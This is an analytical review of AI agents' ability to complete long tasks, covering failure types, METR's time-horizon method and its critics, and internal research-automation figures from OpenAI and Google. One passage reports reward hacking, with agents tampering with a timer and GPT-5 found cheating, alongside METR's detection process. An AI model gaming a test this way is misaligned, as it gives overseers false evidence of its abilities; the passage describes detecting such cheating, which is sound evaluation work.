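The researchers defined seven types of failure. An agent might misread the instruction, miss a change in its surroundings, act on a false assumption, plan badly or build on an earlier mistake. It might lose information that no longer fits in the text it can read, or ignore a constraint that is still in that text. An AI model then labelled the failed runs by type. On a sample of 40, its labels and a human expert's had an agreement score of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts scored only 0.61 with each other, so the boundaries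 between the types are unclear.

Bad planning was the most common label in every domain. It accounted for 95% of failures with the robot arms, 79% with databases and 75% on websites, but only 37% on operating systems, where agents also misread instructions (26%), missed changes in their surroundings (17%) and lost information (15%). The robot figure is weak evidence about agents in general, because the model in those tests had to write out its whole plan before the arms moved, which left little else to go wrong.

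Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their charts don't show this, because they break failures down by domain and by model, not by length. The charts do show that the mix of failures depends on the model. Lost information accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Bad planning was the largest category for both, at 65% and 47%.

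HORIZON and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also seem to disagree about self-conditioning. HORIZON attributes 0.1% of failures on operating systems and 0% elsewhere to the accumulation of earlier mistakes, while *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* estimates 20% to 48%. The figures probably differ because the papers count different things. HORIZON's labels are meant to identify where a run went wrong, so if a bad plan leads to an hour of repeated mistakes, the label is bad planning.

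*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) supports the emphasis on planning. In the study, people marked the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps. Invalid actions, such as a command that the computer rejects, were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from something earlier in the run. Failures usually started with errors of reasoning or planning, and these errors most often made the whole run fail.

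Noticing a mistake and fixing it are separate abilities. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and test results revealed them. Agents that operate a computer through its screen noticed their mistakes but stayed stuck, because they got no feedback on how to fix them.

A better model can correct a smaller share of its errors and still end up with fewer wrong answers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that had to correct their own answers without outside help. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time at first and corrected 27% of its errors. The strongest model was right 94% of the time but corrected only 17% of its errors, perhaps because they were deeper. After correction, about 5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5.

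Agents also lose sight of goals they can still read. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports that agents that completed 40% to 50% of short web tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks came in the middle of a longer history. The relevant information was still available to the model, but the agents mostly lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that had to report the total of a cancelled order. It found the figure but then looked at video games instead of reporting it, and ran out of steps.

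How a user presents the work also matters. *Staying on Task* (2026) found that confusing input formats, difficult individual items and sheer length caused failures that a model's advertised capacity can hide. It advises users to number the items, save finished portions as they go and break the work into simpler units.

### Knowing when to stop

The METR co-author thinks people often overlook poor management of time and resources as a cause of failure. An agent can write a simple function in one go, but to get the best result from a machine-learning experiment in eight hours, it has to decide how long to give each idea and when to drop one that isn't working. Models have a poor sense of how long their own actions take, and they often persist with a failing approach. The co-author gives no measurements of this problem, and it overlaps with bad planning, so it is hard to say how many failures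 it explains.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) offers some direct evidence by comparing versions of an agent trained on example runs of different maximum lengths. The version trained on the shortest runs gave up too easily. The version trained on the longest recovered well from setbacks but didn't stop when it should have. On one simple task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts and averaged 23 rounds, while a version trained with half the length limit succeeded in five and averaged 13. On another task, the version trained on the longest runs often wrote a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting flaw.

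Eight attempts are too few to prove much, but they suggest that persistence is only part of the problem. More training on long runs made the agent keep going whether or not that was wise. The versions trained on examples of medium length did best overall, so the right training may reduce this weakness even if scale alone does not.

### Judgement and expertise

A one-minute programming task usually has a clear right answer. An eight-hour task involves design choices, and a month-long one may involve keeping a client happy or writing code that other people can maintain. The METR co-author suggests that models have worse taste than people who carry out instructions equally well, and so fall behind them as tasks get longer.

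A lack of taste is a more convincing explanation of agents' failures in ordinary work than of METR's results. METR scores even its long tasks automatically, so taste can matter there only where it leads to a better score, for instance by suggesting which experiment to try next. METR's own attempts to test models' judgement also suggest that a lack of taste contributes to failures in ordinary work. It is hard to tell whether models' taste is improving, since tests that a computer can score tend to leave out the part that needs taste.

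Agents may fail on long tasks because they lack narrow expertise. METR requires that a long task not split easily into independent short ones, and the tasks that meet this rule often require specialised know-how, such as how to attack a particular cipher, which is hard to pick up from a web search. The co-author finds this relatively unlikely as an explanation of METR's results, because AI models already know a great deal about cryptography and machine learning. It could explain much more about failures elsewhere. Models will probably get better at specialisms that people have documented thoroughly, but many trades rely on know-how that nobody has written down.

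### Knowledge that comes from doing the job

The knowledge that matters most on a long project may be specific to that project. An engineer who has spent six months on a factory's control system knows why the team abandoned the first design, which sensor gives false readings in cold weather and which manager has to approve a shutdown. These facts depend on one another, and none of them is in any model's training data. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it has to get this knowledge from the text in its context window.

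People who make this argument concede that models beat humans at absorbing new material over seconds or minutes. But they claim that a person's understanding of one complicated situation keeps improving for months, while a model falls behind as the interlinked details accumulate. They think this is why models do so well in programming contests, where the problem statement contains everything needed, and less well on large, old codebases.

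On this view, a task's length matters less than whether a stranger could take it over. A clerk converting 2,000 invoices to a new format could hand the job to an equally able newcomer on any morning with a page of notes, but the factory engineer could not. Agents might therefore manage jobs like the clerk's for weeks and still fail at jobs like the engineer's.

Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described a biologist whose job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem that a model could easily learn to solve. Patel answered that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a typical job involves hundreds of such small judgements that change from day to day. He argued that human workers are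 valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each judgement.

He also noted that AI companies were spending heavily on training models to use web browsers and to build financial models in Excel, which he argued would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. He accepted that it makes sense to teach common tools once, in advance, but thought people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. He expected AI companies to make a start in 2026 on models that learn on the job, and to need another five to ten years to reach the human level.

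A reader of the essay replied that a model may not need to change its parameters to learn. After training on a wide enough variety of tasks, it might be able to enter an unfamiliar situation, work out what to do and keep notes in files. The reader added that an AI company could pool the experience of tens of thousands of copies, which might collect enough data to learn a skill faster than a person could, even if they needed a thousand times as much. That would not work for a skill such as winning a particular war, which nobody can practise repeatedly. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz was also less sceptical than Patel on many of these points.

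Notes and longer texts clearly help with recorded facts. A model can read years of a company's messages in minutes, which no new employee could do. But to write useful notes, an agent must judge which details will matter later, which is difficult in the middle of a complicated project. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) points out that the agent must also find the right note at the right moment, that space for notes is limited, and that notes may not change what the agent does.

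The same paper tests an alternative in which an agent turns its mistakes into small additions to the model's parameters. When a new task resembles an old one, the system switches on the relevant addition. With this method, open models succeeded more often at programming, web search and personal-assistant tasks, and made fewer of the same mistakes when they repeated a task. This is learning on the job, but avoiding a known mistake on a similar task is much easier than building an engineer's understanding of one factory.

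### Which causes shrink as models improve

The clearest improvement is in random slips, which larger models and models that reason both make far less often. Larger models also have less trouble with long texts, at least over a hundred turns. Self-conditioning does not decrease with model size, but reasoning removed it in the one controlled test, and training against loops helped a small model. Expertise should also improve in any field with plenty of written material.

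It is less clear whether agents will soon overcome bad planning and poor use of time. Both were still common in the 2025 models that HORIZON tested, but agents have since completed much longer software tasks, which almost certainly required better planning. In fields without software's quick feedback, the same model would have less information for correcting its mistakes, and its developers would have less data to train it on.

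Judgement that no test can score may improve slowly for the same reason. Local knowledge is a different problem, because even a perfect reasoner would lack it on the first day. A more capable agent could acquire it faster by asking better questions and reading more files, but only if the files contain the answers or a colleague has time to explain.

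## How fast has the length of tasks agents can complete been growing?

Agents have been overcoming these weaknesses quickly in software, and METR has charted the improvement. Its time horizons run from two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Most arguments about the speed of progress start from this series, even those made by people who think it is misleading.

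METR measured the length of tasks AI agents can complete because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps. Its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, also found that the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

### How METR measures a horizon

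METR tests AI models on a public suite that has contained 228 tasks, in 79 families of related tasks, since January 2026. They come from HCAST (a collection of software tasks), RE-Bench (a set of machine-learning research problems) and a batch of shorter tasks. An agent might have to write a working function or a program that sorts items into categories. Because a program marks the results, METR can easily repeat the test on every new model, but tasks that can be marked this way are tidier than most work. METR rates each task on sixteen factors that make real work messy, and the average score is 3.2, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

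The professionals METR times have about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Usually about four people attempt each task. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid times, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's figure instead.

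Leaving out people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If one person finished a task in three hours and three others gave up after six, METR would record three hours, although most of them would have needed more than six. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that counting the failures would raise agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had a reason to ignore them, since people often failed because of something other than the task's length, so the true correction is probably smaller. It would still lengthen the horizons.

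Next, METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, so that the model doesn't fail for trivial reasons such as a badly described tool. Then it launches its usual six attempts at every task in the main suite, each with a limit on time and tokens. (In the original study each model made about eight attempts per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) The attempts could in theory finish in about a day, but METR says restarts, repairs and checks stretch the process to at least a week or two.

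One of those checks is for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the work. For example, an agent told to make a program run faster might tamper with the timer. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, and staff look for others by hand. Several reviewers then decide whether to change the score of each flagged attempt. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning turned up many cases of cheating.

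When METR fits its logistic curve, it gives less weight to each task in a larger family, because similar tasks repeat much of the same information. A family of nine tasks has the same total weight as three unrelated ones.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how METR calculates its uncertainty ranges. METR randomly resamples its task suite, drawing task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the curve to the new sample and repeats the process many times. The published range covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It indicates how much the horizon might have differed if METR had written other tasks of the same sort, but it does not account for errors in the human completion times.

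According to the same note, METR's software mistakenly added a penalty term when fitting the curve until 3 March 2026, so it did not find the best fit to the data. The correction lowered METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours.

### The series since 2019

The table shows 50% horizons for some leading models, with METR's 95% ranges from GPT-4 onwards. The first three figures come from the original suite of 170 tasks, because METR would have had to rework its scaffold to run those models again. The others come from the larger suite, and the figures for models before Claude Opus 4.6 date from before the March correction.

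| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
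| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon grew from two seconds to twelve hours in seven years. That is a factor of 21,600, or a little over 14 doublings, so it doubled about every six months on average. METR estimates doubling times more carefully. It plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models that were the best of their time, fits a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

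The first answer, in March 2025, was about seven months. METR's post on the January 2026 suite sets out how the answer changes with the tasks and the starting date:

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, a doubling every 131 days by about 7, and a doubling every 89 days by about 17. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates roughly tenfold growth a year since 2024, up from 3.3-fold before, and predicts that the pace will fall back once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

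The starting date matters so much because progress was uneven. The best horizon hardly moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, followed in December 2024 with a horizon that Lee gives as 40 minutes. A line that starts in 2024 probably overstates the underlying speed because it begins at the end of a flat year and includes the whole jump that followed. A line that starts in 2019 averages in a slower period that may have little to do with how developers train agents now. The estimate from 2023 is a reasonable compromise, and its range of 107 to 161 days excludes the original estimate of seven months.

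The measured growth rate also depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR enlarged its suite, it removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, mostly to get rid of confusing instructions, faulty scoring and openings for cheating. The estimated time horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower on the new suite, while GPT-5's was 55% higher. Because estimates fell for early models and rose for late ones, the trend became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but that the new suite is still better. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but three models tested on the new tasks got almost the same horizons under both systems.

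The seven-month doubling time was an average over a period of uneven growth. In its March 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to that date much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

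The length of tasks that agents can complete with an 80% success rate has grown slightly more slowly than the length they can complete with a 50% success rate. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon rose from 37 seconds to about an hour, doubling roughly every 5.3 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 4.7 months. METR regards the two trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, though it has not measured them.

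### Where the scale runs out

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. It is this wide because of the test suite, not because the model behaved erratically. METR estimates a time horizon by finding the task length at which an agent's successes give way to failures, and by early 2026 the suite had few tasks that the best agents failed.

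The estimate becomes sensitive to small changes in success on long tasks. Suppose an agent completes 75% of four-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at 12 hours. With 65% success on the eight-hour tasks, the crossing would move to almost 20 hours, and with 55%, to a little over 9. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a change of five percentage points is one or two tasks. The uncertainty is also lopsided, because a bit more success on long tasks makes the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length. This is why METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times its central estimate, while the lower bound is a little under half of it.

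David Rein, a METR researcher whom Lee quotes, wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, which had led the series two months earlier, but the range was too wide to tell whether the jump was real. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, also wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite was nearly saturated and could hardly be used to distinguish levels of ability at the high end.

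On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model in its original series. It added a notice the same day that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were released before then but have no published time horizon on the same task suite. METR warns that the series is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has the staff to test only some of them.

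The human times are also weakest for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26, presumably because timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a 30-hour task would take a skilled professional three working weeks, and some attempts would fail. Even measured times can be capped. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that people work on RE-Bench problems under an eight-hour budget.

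ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis in November 2026, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are more sensitive to errors in those times. If the times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. An error like this has little effect on the growth rate because it moves all the horizons together. For example, if every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles, and the line on the chart moves up without becoming steeper.

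Errors in the task times affect the growth rate only if they differ between short and long tasks. Suppose METR has the right time for its one-minute tasks, but gave its eight-hour tasks to unusually strong people, and an ordinary professional would need sixteen hours. Agents that seemed to progress from one minute to eight hours would have reached sixteen. That is 9.9 doublings in the time METR counted 8.9, so the true doubling time would be a tenth shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data. Systematic error in the experts' estimates would also bias the growth rate, in either direction, because so many of the estimates are for long tasks. But an error of this kind would have to be very large to turn a doubling time of four months into one of seven.

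### What a tenfold gain is worth

Time horizons also rely on human time being a sensible measure of difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it stays flat. This exception affects how much a gain in horizon means. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, and estimated a separate difficulty for each task from how all the AI systems performed on it.

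A made-up example shows how the flat stretch affects horizons. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and that 3-minute tasks have a difficulty of 10 points, 30-minute tasks 11 and five-hour tasks 16. Gaining one point of ability moves a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but moving it from 30 minutes to five hours takes another five points. Both are tenfold gains and look the same size on METR's chart, although the second took five times as much improvement.

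To test whether the bend was real, the paper compared how well each method predicted results that had not been used to fit it. The task families were split into five groups, and each group was predicted from curves fitted on the other four. Both of the paper's versions were more accurate than METR's kind of curve on all twelve measures, although the margins were small for most individual systems. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the corrected horizons fell outside METR's published ranges. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same results.

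GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and o1, seven months later, had one of about 40. Most of that eightfold gain lay in the flat stretch, where a modest improvement in a model lengthens its horizon a lot, so the gain is weaker evidence that agents had crossed a threshold than it reasonably seemed in 2024. The flat stretch may also help to explain why a line fitted from 2024 is so steep.

The evidence for growth since then is firmer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour, was already past the flat stretch in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every three months. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its range, the doubling time was nearly five months, and if it was at the top, under two. The doubling time goes back up to about seven months only if Claude Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its range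 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at the top of its range. That combination is unlikely because METR tested both models on the same tasks, and tasks that happened to overstate one model's horizon would tend to overstate the other's.

So the length of software tasks that agents can complete grew faster in 2025 than METR originally estimated, and the bend in the curve does not explain away the difference. Nobody can tell from these data exactly how much faster it grew.

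Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each system's ability directly, on a scale that doesn't use time, and found that a rescaled plot of those abilities was almost identical to METR's chart. On their evidence, METR's line is a good record of rising ability even where its time labels are misleading, so the steady rise is more reliable than a claim that a given model could do exactly 15 minutes of work.

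### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update to its results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, and that models were weaker at tasks that called for judgement than at coding.

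The spring figures were so vague because METR had to guess how far beyond its longest tasks the best agents would start to fail. Longer tasks fix this because the best agents fail some of them, so METR can again measure where success gives way to failure. In January, adding just 17 long tasks reduced the ratio of Claude Opus 4.5's upper bound to its central estimate from 4.4 to 2.3.

The January revision altered the growth rate by changing the mix of tasks, and a larger change in the mix could do so again. A horizon from the new suite therefore can't simply be added to the old trend line unless METR runs older models on the new tasks too. Task lengths will also be harder to establish. METR could time people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so it will have to rely even more on estimates for tasks that take weeks.

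Nguyen and Fithian warned a month before the update that the relation between human time and difficulty might flatten or steepen beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. If it flattens again, horizons will rise quickly and progress will seem to accelerate. If it steepens, horizons will stall even if models keep improving at the same pace. A chart of horizons alone can't distinguish these cases from a real change in the speed of progress. Nguyen and Fithian's plot of difficulty against time could, if enough models attempt the new tasks.

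### Other kinds of work

METR has also tried its method on tasks outside its own suite and found similar exponential trends in other domains, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If an agent's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, and both double every 4.3 months, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years and five months. Agents could then manage only short tasks in that field while managing long ones in software, even though progress is equally fast in both.

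It is less certain that progress is equally fast in every field. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration in three of the several measures it examined, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have focused their training on both fields, where computers can check the answers. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no access to external tools, though there were too few early results to be sure. Task length may therefore typically double every 4.3 months in fields with easily checked answers, but more slowly in others.

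In some domains, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian recount that in 2025 Kwa and Cheng of METR found little relationship between the two on questions about videos. Mertens and colleagues also found human time to be a poor predictor in a 2026 study that drew on thousands of workers' evaluations of tasks from many jobs.

A horizon means very little when task length hardly affects success, as METR's own formula shows. In that case k, which sets how steeply success falls with length, is close to zero and the curve is almost level, so a tiny shift up or down greatly changes the length at which it crosses 50%. With k at 0.1, a model that succeeds at 55% of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about 7 hours. At 60% the horizon is 58 hours, and at 45% it is 8 minutes. A developer could improve a model's success rate by five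 points and truthfully announce a horizon eight times as long, although the model had become only slightly better at tasks of every length.

For these domains, hours are not a good measure of how fast task length has been growing. It is better to track the share of tasks agents complete and how quickly it is rising. Nguyen and Fithian also suggest looking for other scales. They think the approach could help the public follow progress in robotics, but that human time may be the wrong measure there.

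## Do the gains hold in real work?

A tidy test can overstate what agents manage at work in two ways. Agents may manage much shorter tasks at work than in the test, and the length they manage at work may also grow more slowly. If both lengths grow at the same pace, work lags the test by a fixed delay. At METR's rate since 2023, agents that manage tasks an eighth as long at work stay about 13 months behind their test results. If the length at work grows at half the pace, the ratio between the two lengths doubles about every nine months.

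The level is probably lower in real work. Lee points out that real tasks often connect to other tasks and involve other people, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues can disagree about whether someone did the task well. Tasks that a program can mark have none of these problems. It is much harder to say whether these complications also slow the growth, and hardly anyone had published figures on this before 2026.

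### Inside OpenAI

The best figures come from the AI companies themselves, which use agents heavily in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents finished research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers gave agents these tasks because they wanted the results, rather than because a computer could grade them, so the figures are better evidence about real work than benchmark scores are. But the figures come from an AI company, where the staff know the tools unusually well and much of the job is programming. The success rates and human times are also estimates. In an earlier report in September, OpenAI called its measurement efforts preliminary.

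Success depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site ixbt.com, gives two more of OpenAI's figures, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. By broader category, agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

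The 54-point gap between monitoring and inference code is far larger than the 11-point gap between the two length brackets in October. This suggests the kind of work matters more than how long it takes, although monitoring tasks may simply be shorter. The pattern fits the causes of failure. An agent that watches a training run reads numbers as they arrive and reports faults. Code that serves a model to users has to run fast and fit a large existing system, and its mistakes may not show up until many people are using it.

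OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. If a team gives its agents 20 monitoring tasks and 80 tasks on inference code, the agents complete about 36 of the 100 at OpenAI's rates. If the team later gives them 60 monitoring tasks and 40 coding tasks, the same agents complete about 57, so the success rate rises by 21 points without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a human, but this wouldn't reveal the problem if the two kinds of task took equally long. The figures could also understate the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

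An agent can be useful even if it needs human help. Fortune (2026) reported from OpenAI's September figures that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction during such a task has failed a test of autonomy but may still have saved most of a day. This helps to explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents so highly. When they were asked what they would give up to keep agents for three months, their median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These questions were hypothetical, and the researchers' employer sells the product. TechRadar also notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

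### Google's figures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but found that some parts were becoming automated, with people still involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (ixbt.com, 2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. But agents handled only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. It also reports that Argon solved only about half of the tasks in one of the company's internal tests.

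The gap between 75% and 12% fairly reflects where agents stood. They could write most of the lines, but someone usually had to step in before a change was finished. These figures don't measure a time horizon, because they aren't broken down by how long the work would take a person. They also depend on how much Google's engineers choose to delegate, so a cautious team could keep the share low even as its agents improved.

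### A rough horizon for research at OpenAI

OpenAI's two brackets are just enough to estimate a time horizon of the kind METR publishes. METR's curve, p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), can be rearranged to

(t/h)^k = (1 − p) / p

where h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls with length. Take the geometric middle of each bracket, about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, as its typical length. In October the right-hand side was 0.54/0.46, or 1.17, for the shorter tasks and 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, for the longer ones. Doubling the length therefore multiplied it by 1.58, which makes k about 0.66 and h about 2.2 hours. The same sums for March give a k of 1 and an h of about 50 minutes.

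By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubled in about five. The estimate is rough because the March value lies well below the shortest tasks OpenAI reported on, two points are too few to test whether the curve fits, and the mix of tasks may have shifted. A weaker claim doesn't depend on fitting a curve. In October agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 23% in March of tasks half as long. So the task length at which agents succeeded 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

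METR's numbers for the same period are much higher. It measured a horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That is roughly seven times the 50 minutes that OpenAI's researchers were getting in March. If both figures are right, agents in OpenAI's own research were then about a year behind agents in METR's tests.

### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that the gap is far wider than that. He compares the companies' internal figures with forecasts at an 80% success rate. When matched to the same models, the horizons forecast from test scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast progress, are 111 and 114 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied, so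 the gap was widening.

His largest ratios compare the companies' figures with the horizon of the best model anywhere on 1 September 2026, which his method puts at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate of Google's (about 9 minutes). The curve through OpenAI's two brackets gives 16 minutes for October, so his figure for OpenAI is plausible if the curve holds for tasks that short.

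The 26.7-hour figure is the weaker half of the comparison because METR never measured it. Naam's method converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into a METR-style horizon. In February, METR measured an 80% horizon of about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would have taken 4.7 doublings in under seven months, or one every six weeks. The fastest rate METR has fitted to its own data is one every 89 days. Some of the difference may be real, since Claude Mythos Preview did very well in METR's tests in May, but nobody has checked such a conversion against tasks long enough to test it. OpenAI's internal horizon is a quarter to a fifth of the hour that METR measured.

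In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections to the comparison. One is that the index may be the wrong measure, and the six-week doublings partly support this objection. It weakens the claim that forecasts are 33 or 133 times too high, but it does not change the low internal success rates.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' internal figures would be a poor guide to the best agents. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI, and he criticises it for making METR redact the strongest evidence from a report on Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises what METR did publish. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3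 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. The published conclusions are evidence of a faster pace, but they rest largely on benchmark scores and don't show how often Anthropic's agents finish a four-hour job. In any case, a lead for Anthropic would do more to explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which involve the best model from any company, than those of 33 and 41, which Naam matched to the companies' own models.

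The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, has the largest effect on the numbers. METR throws out tasks it finds faulty, but a researcher may ask an agent for something nobody could do, because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. If that were true of a fifth of OpenAI's tasks at every length, agents would have completed 57.5% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks in October, and 44% of the longer ones. A curve through those points has a 50% horizon of 4.1 hours instead of 2.2, and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16. The 80% horizon grows by a larger factor because an agent can't complete more than 80% of its tasks if a fifth of them are impossible, however short they are. The one-fifth is invented, and the true share could be much smaller, but a comparison at 80% success, the rate Naam chose, is very sensitive to it.

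All this supports Naam's claim that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than in tests. The gap could be anywhere from a few-fold to more than thirtyfold, depending on the success rate and how much one trusts the forecasts.

### Objections to METR's chart

Other critics object to the METR chart itself. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the tasks METR chose and the people it timed. He notes that METR's own paper lists five ways its tasks differ from real ones. Computers score the tasks, no other agents are involved, few tasks have resource limits that matter, few punish a single mistake, and little changes unless the agent changes it. METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and in the original study no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result.

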